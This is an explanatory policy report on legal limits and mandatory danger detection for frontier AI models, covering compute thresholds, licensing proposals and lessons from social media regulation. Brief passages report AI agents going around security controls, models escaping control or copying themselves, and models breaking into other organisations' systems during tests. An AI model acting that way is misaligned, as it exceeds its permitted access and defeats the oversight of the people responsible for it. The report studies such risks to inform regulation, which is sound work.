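# Binding Limits on Frontier AI Development and Mandatory Threat Detection

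## What a binding limit and a duty to detect are

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time, such as the largest systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A binding limit is a legal rule, backed by a penalty, that forbids, delays or sets conditions on such a model's training, internal use or release. A duty to detect is a legal duty to look for dangers in the model. A duty to report is weaker because a company that doesn't look for dangers may have nothing to report.

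The dispute is over who must look for danger in a frontier model, who may stop the model if danger is found, and what evidence is enough to stop it. Developers have mostly answered these questions for themselves. That was still largely true in the United States in late November 2026, when Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, described federal safeguards as mainly voluntary and noted that the bills in Congress for audits, tests and shutdown powers had not become law. Officials may already have been stopping models without those laws. In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) claimed that the Trump administration was regularly preventing frontier releases "based on unspecified criteria", which would mean that outsiders could not tell what evidence it relied on.

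The matter became urgent in 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser, according to the company's June legislative proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September, during a series of safety incidents across the industry, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

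The US and UK governments both test frontier models, sometimes before release. The US does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, and the UK through the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom, suggested that this testing might help settle which risk evaluations deserve trust. Skill at testing does not give a body the legal power to forbid a release, and a law could give that power to a different body.

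### From a promise to a ban

The possible rules, from the weakest to the strongest, are these:

1. Voluntary promise: a developer publishes a safety framework, a written policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a test shows danger, and stays free to rewrite it.
2. Disclosure: the law obliges the developer to publish its framework and a summary of its test results.
3. Incident report: the developer must notify an authority after a defined harm, near miss or loss of control.
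4. Duty to test: the developer must run tests for dangers, whatever it expects to find.
5. Outside audit: an independent assessor checks the developer's tests and claims.
6. Review before release: the developer may not release a model until a public body or an approved assessor has examined it.
7. Licence: a developer needs permission before it may train a frontier model at all.
8. Halt order: an agency or court stops the training, internal use or release of a particular model.
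9. Ban: the law forbids a class of models outright.

Most of these already exist or have at least been drafted. METR, a research organisation that measures what models can do, lists twelve developers with a published framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure and incident reports and protects whistleblowers, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The European Union's AI Act includes a duty to test. Mondaq lists model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity among the Act's duties for the most powerful models. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to Tam. Some proposals would add an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the company with access like an employee's.

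The stronger American rules are still proposals. In an essay also called *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a review before release, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test each model, and the government could block or reverse the release of one that presents unacceptable risks. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a licence that would allow only developers who submit to oversight to train potentially risky systems. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* covers a bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders that would ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

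A developer can meet every duty to disclose, report, test and admit auditors, and still release a model that did badly on all its tests, unless another rule prevents it. Strictly speaking, binding limits therefore begin with review before release. But this ranking is only a rough guide to how much each measure constrains a company. A licence that officials grant to every applicant constrains a company less than an audit whose bad result drives away customers, and the strength of a halt order depends on the grounds on which an agency may issue it.

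In the United States, either the states or the federal government can write the rule. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, so a weak federal statute with broad preemption could leave developers with fewer duties than they had before. Anthropic says Congress should preempt state safety laws only if the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposal.

### Training, internal use and release

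Rules on release are the easiest to write because release is a public event with a date, but a model can do harm before then. Thieves can steal it, or it can escape its developers' control while still inside the company. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment therefore proposes that a developer without adequate safeguards should not even store a model with certain dangerous abilities. The primer adds that, in practice, this likely means pausing development once warning signs appear.

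OpenAI's early Preparedness Framework, as the Carnegie primer describes it, set separate limits on release and development. OpenAI graded each danger as low, medium, high or critical. After safeguards, it would release only models graded medium or below, but it could keep developing those graded high. It would not further develop a model still graded critical.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, often before any public release. It matters most for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors; the "full" kind has no human involvement. A rule on release does not restrict this, since a developer can do it without releasing the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, therefore asks for "speed limits" as well as tests. Common Dreams reports that his outline includes risk assessments before training or internal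 deployment and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build the next one.

European law applies to some AI models before they are released. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Open Future (2025) quotes, excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Yet in its guidelines on the Act, the European Commission (2025) expects companies to notify it if they are training, or planning to train, a model above the relevant threshold that they intend to sell. The duty depends on the intention to put the model on the market, so a model that a company keeps purely for its own work is harder for the law to cover.

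A limit on training applies earliest and rests on the least evidence, because there is no model to test yet. An official deciding whether to permit the training run has only the planned amount of computation, the record of earlier models and the developer's security arrangements. Waiting until release provides far better evidence, but by then the developer may have been using the model for months.

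### What a duty to detect can cover

A law that requires companies to look for danger must specify where to look, and one place is the model's abilities. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful, such as carry out a cyberattack or help make a biological weapon. The Carnegie primer describes how a rule can use such a test through an "if-then commitment". The developer names a "tripwire" capability in advance, such as advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. If the model has that capability, the developer may release it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. People who disagree about how soon the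 danger will come can still agree on the commitment, because it requires little of the developer if the model never reaches the tripwire. The test is the weak point of this approach because, although a model that succeeds has the ability, one that fails may only have been prompted badly.

A developer can also look for threats in what customers do with the model. Tests of the model's abilities cannot reveal misuse, because the same skill can serve good and bad ends. Anthropic notes that a model that finds software flaws helps both the people who patch them and the people who exploit them. To catch misuse, a developer has to examine accounts and conversations for signs that someone is preparing an attack, which reduces users' privacy. It may be unable to see this activity if it has published the weights, because anyone can then run the model on their own machines. The California report acknowledges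 that makers of open models may lack information about downstream use.

Detection can also cover what a model does unprompted while working. An AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, may take steps that nobody requested, such as going around a security control that blocks its task. Such a case involves no misuse by a customer, and a test of ability may have shown only that the model *could* do it. The evidence is in records of the model's actions, and much of it comes from inside the developer's own systems, where outsiders cannot see. OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 gives this kind of detection priority. According to Anews, its first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

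Incident-reporting laws rely on companies already doing much of this monitoring. The California report notes that companies can accurately report only the events they are equipped to monitor for, and it cites evidence of low compliance with even mandatory reporting in other fields, such as adverse reactions to vaccines. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies' frameworks concentrate on categories fixed in advance, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and define no process for detecting new threats.

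A statute could easily copy that gap. Anthropic's proposal covers only biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, partly to keep the government's power narrow. Such a list is enforceable because an inspector can check whether the company ran the tests. A general duty to find unknown dangers would cover more, but regulators would struggle to prove that a company failed to look for something nobody had thought of.

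### Which models the rules cover

No one proposes to put every chatbot through all this, so each rule needs a line above which it applies. The most common is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation; Third Way, a Washington think tank, likens the count to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. For large language models the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

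FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text (words or parts of words) it trains on. The formula includes a six because, for each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to correct the error. The formula assumes a "dense" model, one that uses every parameter for every token.

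Take a dense model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the 10^25 line in the EU's AI Act, so the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk" and adds duties to assess and reduce it. The Commission allows companies a 30 percent error in their estimates, but 30 percent less is still 2.5 × 10^25, which is above the line. The model's total is below the 10^26 line that President Biden set in Executive Order 14110, which President Trump has since revoked. California kept that line in SB 53. The same model would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach it.

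A company can also count operations from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. The example would take 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips about 84 days, using the Commission's figures of 989 trillion operations a second per chip at peak and half of that achieved. The data centre's operator could check such a figure, but nobody currently does so independently, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes rely on companies' own reports.

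The Commission counts all computation that contributes to the model's abilities, with some exceptions. If a developer generates 100 private text samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Safety tests do not count, so a company cannot exceed the threshold by running more of them. The computation used to train a larger "parent" model is also excluded when the developer passes that model's abilities on to a smaller one, a technique known as distillation. This is a sizeable omission, since the smaller model may be more capable than one would expect from its own total.

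Setting a threshold and deciding what happens above it are separate choices. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposed international agreements and distinguishes strict thresholds, above which training is forbidden, from regulated thresholds, above which it needs a licence or monitoring. Four of the proposals give figures. Two set strict thresholds, at 10^24 and 10^25, and would forbid the 3.6 × 10^25 model in the example. The other two would permit it under regulation, because they start regulating at 10^25 and forbid training only above 10^27.

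Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. A company can estimate compute before training starts, but it can't do the same for test results. How well compute tracks danger was one of the disputes over California's failed SB 1047 in 2024. The California report advises legislators, if they use compute at all, to use it as a cheap first filter and not on its own.

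A capability threshold reflects danger more directly because it is based on what the model can do, but it can be applied only once there is a model to test, and experts have to agree on the tests. OpenAI's November proposal would use perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. A perplexity of eight means the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity gives companies a common scale for general progress, but it cannot show whether a model could design a virus, and OpenAI would combine it with other evaluations.

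Revenue and research spending measure the company rather than the model. SB 53 puts its heavier duties on developers with revenues above $500 million, according to BillTrack50's summary. Officials can read that figure from the accounts, and start-ups avoid the paperwork. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. The California report cautions against thresholds based on company size because small firms, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential models, and because a giant in another industry might fall under the rules merely for trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending avoids some of these problems, since it covers a laboratory that spends heavily before it sells anything.

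Anthropic would combine the measures, applying its rules to models above 10^25 FLOP from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The 400-billion-parameter model would be covered if its maker earned $600 million from AI, but exempt if its maker earned $100 million and spent $300 million on research.

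## Social media regulation since 1996, and what it shows about AI

Both sides in the dispute over frontier AI cite the history of social media. Supporters of binding limits say that governments waited until the harm was done and the companies were too powerful to regulate. Opponents answer that the American internet industry grew because regulation was light, and that later, stricter laws restricted speech and did little for safety.

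### Section 230 and the incentive to look away

American platform law began as a response to a detection problem. In 1991 a federal court in New York held that CompuServe, an online service that did not review what it carried, was not liable for a defamatory newsletter. Four years later a New York state court reached the opposite result for Prodigy, a rival that screened its message boards. The two rulings made a service legally safer if it didn't review what its users posted.

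Congress removed that incentive in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts, and it protects a platform that takes posts down in good faith. But it did not require platforms to look for harmful material. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the immunity applied even when a victim had told the service about defamatory posts.

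In *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, Schonander and MacCarthy (2026) credit Section 230's immunity with making the modern internet possible, but blame it for letting platforms become sources of disinformation, extremism and risks to children's mental health. They urge lawmakers not to repeat the mistake with AI. An exact repeat is unlikely. They note that lawyers generally accept that Section 230 does not cover generative AI, because the company's model partly produces the content, and that people are already suing AI companies for defamation and wrongful death. AI developers thus start with more legal exposure than platforms did, but a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt, and the plaintiff must prove what caused the injury.

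### Europe's move from deadlines to risk assessments

Other governments imposed duties that Section 230 lacked. It took years for any of these duties to lead to a fine, and Australia's had led to none by early November 2026.

| Law | Proposed | First fine | Maximum fine for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany's NetzDG | March 2017 | July 2019 | €50 million |
| EU Digital Services Act | December 2020 | December 2025 | 6% of worldwide turnover |
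| UK Online Safety Act | April 2019 (white paper) | October 2025 | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| Australia's minimum age | November 2024 | None | A$99 million |

Germany's Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. After a complaint, a network had 24 hours to remove a "manifestly unlawful" post and generally seven days to deal with less obvious cases. It did not have to search for such posts itself. The best-known fines were for procedural failures. In 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for publishing incomplete figures on complaints, and in 2022 it fined Telegram about €5.1 million for lacking a proper complaints channel and a legal contact in Germany.

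NetzDG is one of the few platform laws with a measured effect on harm outside the internet. *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez-Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2022) found that posts became less hateful after the law took effect. Comparing areas, it also estimated that anti-refugee crimes fell by about 1 percent for each standard deviation of far-right social media use. That effect is modest, and the law had a drawback that is harder to measure. Human Rights Watch objected in 2018 that a company risked a large fine for leaving up an unlawful post but no penalty for deleting a lawful one.

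The EU first tried to limit disinformation through a voluntary code of practice. Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed it in 2018 and reported on their own progress. A 2020 Commission review found that signatories applied the code unevenly and that there were no common measures for comparing them. The Commission obtained a stronger version in 2022, but Twitter left it in 2023 without penalty. In 2025 the Commission brought the code under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which had by then turned the main promises into legal duties. Under the DSA, a platform with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the serious risks of its service every year, act to reduce them and pay for an independent audit.

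By December 2026 the Commission had opened more than a dozen DSA proceedings and reached 20 preliminary findings of a breach, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had fined three companies. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists fines of €120 million for X and, for the online marketplaces Temu and AliExpress, €200 million and €550 million, a total of €870 million.

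The X case took two years and concerned things that officials could check fairly directly. Fabbri (2026), in *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*, lists them as a misleading "verified" badge, an inaccessible archive of advertisements and restrictions on researchers' access to data. X's staff spent an average of 53 to 79 seconds reviewing each account that applied for the badge. These details are public because a committee of the US House of Representatives released the decision in January 2026. The Commission had not published the decision. Alaphilippe (2026), in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*, reports that when a European research group asked why, the Commission replied that publication could make companies less willing to cooperate.

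The marketplace cases are more relevant to detection because they concerned whether the companies had looked properly for unsafe or illegal goods. According to The Brussels Times' *EU fines Temu €200m as mystery tests reveal unsafe baby toys*, Temu's risk assessment relied on general information about online retail instead of evidence about Temu. In a mystery shopping exercise, a very high percentage of the selected chargers failed basic safety tests, and many baby toys posed medium to high risks. The Commission said AliExpress had overstated how well it found and removed illegal goods.

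On 3 December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had failed to adequately assess and address scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the risk appeared, largely unchanged, in Meta's first four annual assessments. Meta could still contest the finding. If the Commission is right, a company can report a danger every year, as the law requires, and still leave most of it in place. A duty to detect needs someone outside the company to test whether its assessment is true, as the mystery shoppers did with Temu.

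The Commission defends its pace by saying that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services more than fines. Late in November it closed another case against Meta after the company made concessions, inSüdthüringen reports. Euronews' *Temu falls into line as EU backs its action plan* (2026) describes a similar outcome for Temu. Both companies changed their conduct, but the Commission has yet to show how much those changes reduced harm.

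Britain's Online Safety Act, passed in 2023, also requires platforms to assess and reduce risks, in this case from illegal content and material harmful to children. The regulator, Ofcom, began enforcing the first duties in March 2025. Its first fine was £20,000, against the message board 4chan for ignoring requests for information, and its largest that year was £1 million, against a pornography company with inadequate age checks. Ofcom reported that visits to pornography sites fell by about a third in the three months after the checks began in July 2025. Use of virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location, rose sharply at the same time, so part of the fall may be due to users in Britain who appeared to be abroad.

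### Australia's minimum age

Australia moved faster, passing a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts on 29 November 2024, about a week after the government introduced the bill. The 2026 article *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* cites a government-commissioned study in which about 70 percent of users aged 10 to 15 had seen harmful content and 14 percent had experienced grooming. Since 10 December 2025, the law has required platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from holding accounts, but it lets them choose the method.

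The regulator surveyed children just before the law took effect and again three months later. The share of 10- to 15-year-olds with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 percent, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026). Half of those who kept an account said the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing. The share of parents unaware of their child's recent social media use rose from 23.3 to 33.3 percent, so the law may have made some of this use harder for parents to see.

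An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found even less change in use. It followed 408 adolescents and compared those just under 16 with those just over it. It found no clear evidence of the sharp drop in use below the age line that would be expected if the law were working. More than 85 percent of the under-16s still used restricted platforms. However, the study was small, and the sample was chosen to detect a gap of 45 percentage points in daily use, so it could easily have missed a more ordinary effect. Daily use among 14- and 15-year-olds did fall from 78 to 69 percent, while it rose among those over 16.

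Amrit Kaur Purba, who wrote a commentary on the study, concluded that "legislating a restriction is not the same as enforcing one", according to Psychiatric News' *Despite Australia's Ban, Youth Still Use Social Media Daily*. The regulator had been relying on the platforms' own reports, so it asked for more power to compel them to hand over documents. It gained that power in September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push*, which puts the new maximum fine at A$99 million. The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban* puts it at A$109.2 million and says the government expected to take five platforms to court.

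That lawsuit was still in preparation on 4 November, when the High Court finished hearing a challenge to the law from Reddit and a rights group. They argue that it violates the freedom of political communication implied in Australia's constitution. The government's lawyer told the judges it was unclear whether the age-checking technology was weak or the platforms had failed to use it, according to The Straits Times' *Australia social media teen ban a 'modest' step*. To protect privacy, platforms may not demand government identity documents, according to the Associated Press' *Australia argues in court that social media ban is needed* (2026), but they had still closed 5 million accounts by July.

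### The American record in Congress and the courts

The US Congress has passed a few narrow laws, including the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours from a victim's request to remove intimate images published without consent. Broader bills have failed. The Honest Ads Act of 2017 would have required platforms to disclose who paid for political advertisements. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care that their designs do not harm minors, passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the full House never voted on it. In September 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who co-wrote it, was still calling for it to become law.

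States passed laws to fill the gap, but courts blocked many of them on free-speech grounds, including an Arkansas law that required parental consent for minors' accounts. In June 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check visitors' ages.

Juries have recently done more than Congress to hold social media companies accountable. Plaintiffs have gotten around Section 230 by suing over design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling instead of over what users posted. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she became addicted to their services as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. The same week, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about how safe its platforms were for children. Both companies said they would appeal.

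A verdict about one plaintiff does not establish how much harm social media does to teenagers in general. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that reviews of the research find only small associations between social media use and adolescent mental health. Legislators who now call their delay on social media a mistake are therefore still acting on disputed evidence, which matters for the comparison with AI.

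### Free speech and compelled reports

Even a law that only requires companies to file reports can fail in an American court. California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to report to the state twice a year on how they moderated content. They had to say whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference. X Corp. sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment. California settled in February 2025 and agreed not to enforce them.

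The First Amendment protects companies from compelled speech as well as from censorship. Courts are more lenient when the government makes a business disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it sells, a standard from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising. The Ninth Circuit decided that AB 587 went further because it made companies reveal their opinions on contested political categories. It therefore applied strict scrutiny, a test that few laws pass and that requires a law to be narrowly tailored to serve a compelling state interest.

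The risk that a court will strike down an AI disclosure law depends on what developers have to disclose. A law has a good chance of surviving if it requires facts about a product, such as the date of a security breach, the amount of computation used in training or the score on a specified hacking test. A law requiring reports on whether a model spreads "disinformation" would be much more like AB 587. A statement that a model poses an acceptable risk of catastrophe is a harder case, because it is partly a judgment, even if engineers make it. California's SB 53 reduces this problem by defining catastrophic risk in terms of deaths, injuries and financial damage, and by having developers publish policies that they write themselves.

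Keeping reports confidential may not avoid the objection. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, decided a few weeks before the X case, the same court upheld an injunction against a California rule requiring companies to assess in writing how their services might expose children to harmful content. Companies did not have to publish these assessments, only give them to the state on request, but the court objected that they still had to express an opinion about the harm. Neither case involved AI, and a judge could reasonably treat a test for virus design differently from an opinion on what children should read.

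A duty to run the test is easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a duty to describe the results, since it regulates what a company does rather than what it says. A developer might reply that software and its output are speech. That argument is stronger against a rule on what a chatbot may say about politics than against a rule on whether a model can break into a bank's computer systems.

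### What child abuse law requires companies to find

The law on child sexual abuse material is the closest precedent for mandatory detection. The material is illegal almost everywhere, few people dispute the harm, and software can recognise known images. Yet American law does not require platforms to search for it, and the reporting statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, explicitly imposes no duty to search or to monitor users. A platform that learns of such material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and a knowing failure to report can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

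As a result, reporting is very uneven. In 2023 Facebook sent the center about 17.8 million reports, while Apple sent 267. Much of the gap comes from how widely each company scans, though their services also differ. Apple had announced a system to check photos uploaded to its cloud storage but abandoned it in 2022 after privacy campaigners objected.

Congress left out a duty to search partly because of the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches by the government. A private company may look through files on its own service and pass what it finds to the police. If a statute orders the search, a court may treat the company as the government's agent, as the Supreme Court did in 1989 with railways that tested their workers for drugs under federal rules. The search might then need a warrant. Without one, a judge could exclude the evidence from a trial, which would make it harder to convict the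 people identified by the search.

In the European Union, the same dispute has been about privacy. In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting courts or independent authorities issue "detection orders", which would make a messaging service search for known and new images of child sexual abuse and for attempts to groom children. Critics called the plan "chat control". A service with end-to-end encryption cannot read its users' messages, so it would have to scan them on the user's device before they were sent. The EU's data protection authorities warned of general and indiscriminate scanning. In November 2025 the member states' governments agreed on a negotiating position without mandatory orders. The DSA requires the largest platforms to study their risks, but it forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post.

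That division fits AI quite well. A developer can test its own model for dangerous abilities without reading anyone's messages, so neither the Fourth Amendment nor European privacy law is much of an obstacle. The same is true for records of what the developer's own agents do in its own systems. A law that made developers scan every customer's conversations for signs of an attack would face those legal objections in full. The scanning would also be harder than it is for abuse images, because software can compare an image with a database of known ones, but there is no equivalent database of the questions a future terrorist might ask.

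Even a good detector would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose people hold a billion conversations with AI systems each day, and 100 of those conversations involve preparation for a serious attack. A detector that catches 99 percent of the real cases and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the innocent ones would flag 99 real cases and about a million innocent conversations. About one alarm in 10,000 would be genuine. A developer can narrow the search, for example to accounts that repeatedly ask about dangerous pathogens, but someone would still have to read many private exchanges to find the few real threats.

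### How far the comparison with AI holds

Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a May 2023 hearing on AI by admitting that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media." Two months earlier, the writer Yuval Noah Harari and the technology critics Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had called social media humanity's "first contact" with AI, and said that humanity lost. Blackburn (2026) writes in *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* that if Congress had passed light rules for online platforms, including a privacy standard, "we would have the foundation to address many of the AI threats".

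Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the comparison at the 2023 hearing. "This is not social media," he told the senators, because people use a chatbot as a tool to produce content, which then spreads by other means. Senator Ted Cruz accepted the comparison but used it to argue for regulating AI lightly. At a hearing in May 2025, he said America came to lead the internet because of its light regulation in the 1990s. But by September 2026 he was backing a bipartisan AI bill, according to Reuters' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

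Altman is right about what the law would regulate. Most social media laws concern what people say or see, which is why American courts have blocked so many of them. The central proposals for frontier AI concern abilities such as finding software flaws or designing pathogens. The court rulings against social media laws are therefore a poor guide to the prospects of a narrow AI safety law, but adding rules on disinformation or bias could expose it to the same legal challenges.

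The harm from AI is also easier to test for in one respect, because researchers can ask a model to break into a test network and see whether it succeeds. They could not measure Instagram's effect on teenage depression in a laboratory, so they still argue over small correlations. But outsiders could use Instagram or buy a toy from Temu, whereas they cannot examine a model that a developer uses only internally. An AI regulator would therefore depend more on access to the company.

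The small number of frontier developers makes AI easier to regulate than social media. Platforms carry billions of posts and marketplaces have sellers who return under new names, whereas METR counted only twelve developers with a published frontier safety policy. An agency could plausibly examine each of these developers' most capable models before release, but no agency could examine every post. This advantage shrinks as smaller companies catch up or developers publish model weights.

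The slowness of the social media laws is a strong reason not to copy them for AI. The DSA took five years to go from proposal to first fine. On that schedule, a law proposed when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 would produce its first fine in 2028, long after developers had replaced the model. Australia passed its law in days but then needed a second one to give its regulator adequate powers. A late fine may still improve a platform that will exist for decades, but it cannot undo the theft of a model or the release of a pathogen. Senator Mark Warner made a related complaint that the bipartisan AI bill relied too much on reports after the event, telling Reuters, "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back."

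The strongest evidence for the comparison comes from inside the companies. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, released internal documents, including a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook said critics had misread the research and that many girls found Instagram helpful. Court filings made public in November 2025 described another internal study, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended that project and said its method was flawed. Whatever the studies' merits, the public learned about them from a whistleblower and a lawsuit, because no law required the company to share them.

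AI developers have so far been more open about some of their failures. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Developers could become less open as the legal and commercial costs of disclosure rise. Critics used Facebook's own research against it, and companies that saw this may decide to do less research. A law that only requires developers to report what they find would give them another reason to do less. It would put them in much the same position as Prodigy in 1995, which was worse off for screening its users' posts than a service that did not. The history of social media regulation is therefore clearer evidence for requiring tests that outsiders can check than for any particular limit on what developers may build.

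## 2023 to 2024: calls for licences and voluntary promises

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. Elon Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the letter.

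The request was fairly narrow. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling systems they had already released. But the letter lacked details that a law would need. Fortune (2023) noted that the letter did not explain how anyone would verify a pause. Its threshold was also hard to apply. The letter referred to systems "more powerful" than GPT-4 and the FAQs to models "larger" than GPT-4. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor the computation used to train it, so a rival laboratory could only guess where the threshold was.

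MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) reported that the pause had not happened. By then Musk had announced his own AI company, xAI.

### The case for a licence

Sam Altman proposed a more permanent limit at a Senate hearing in May 2023. He wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to withdraw the licence from companies that broke safety standards. Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) of the hearing shows he also wanted independent audits and specific tests before release, for example of whether a model could copy itself and escape. He did not think the models of 2023 needed a licence, but he wanted the scheme ready for the much more capable systems he expected later.

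Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, preferred a review like the one for new medicines, in which a developer would have to show outside scientists that a model's benefits outweighed its harms. This is stricter than Altman's proposal, because a model can pass every test on a list without being shown to be safe.

IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency. She wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than the technology itself, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that people can use the same tool to write a joke or to commit something like election fraud, so it would be hard to separate the two with a rule based on uses, but Hirono couldn't picture a workable licensing scheme either.

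Later in May, OpenAI also called for an international authority that could inspect the most capable systems, require audits and restrict their deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Altman had dropped his support for permits by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed case for licensing, arguing that self-regulation would probably not be enough. Several of its 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, although the paper states that neither they nor their employers necessarily endorsed all of it. The paper gives three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse of a model once it is in wide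 use, and a stolen or published model spreads quickly.

Their answer had three building blocks:

- **Standards:** experts, companies and civil society would agree on safety practices, which could later become legal requirements.
- **Visibility:** regulators would learn what developers were doing through disclosure, audits and protected whistleblowers.
- **Enforcement:** an authority would penalise companies that broke the standards or, for the riskiest work, require a licence.

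A licence could apply to release alone or to development as well. Anderljung and colleagues thought that requiring one only at release might be too late, because a model could be stolen or used internally before then. They pointed out that American law already controls some dangerous research before there is any product. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate to fly, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and accept inspections.

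Even so, they would reserve licensing for activities where evidence suggested a risk of large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate, and they did not recommend it for the models of 2023. They also warned that hasty rules could become outdated, burden safety research and strengthen the largest companies, and that a regulator without enough expertise could end up serving the industry. Those cautions matter because the tests that a licensing agency would rely on barely existed, so an agency set up that summer would have had no settled way to decide when to use its power to refuse a model.

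### What governments did instead

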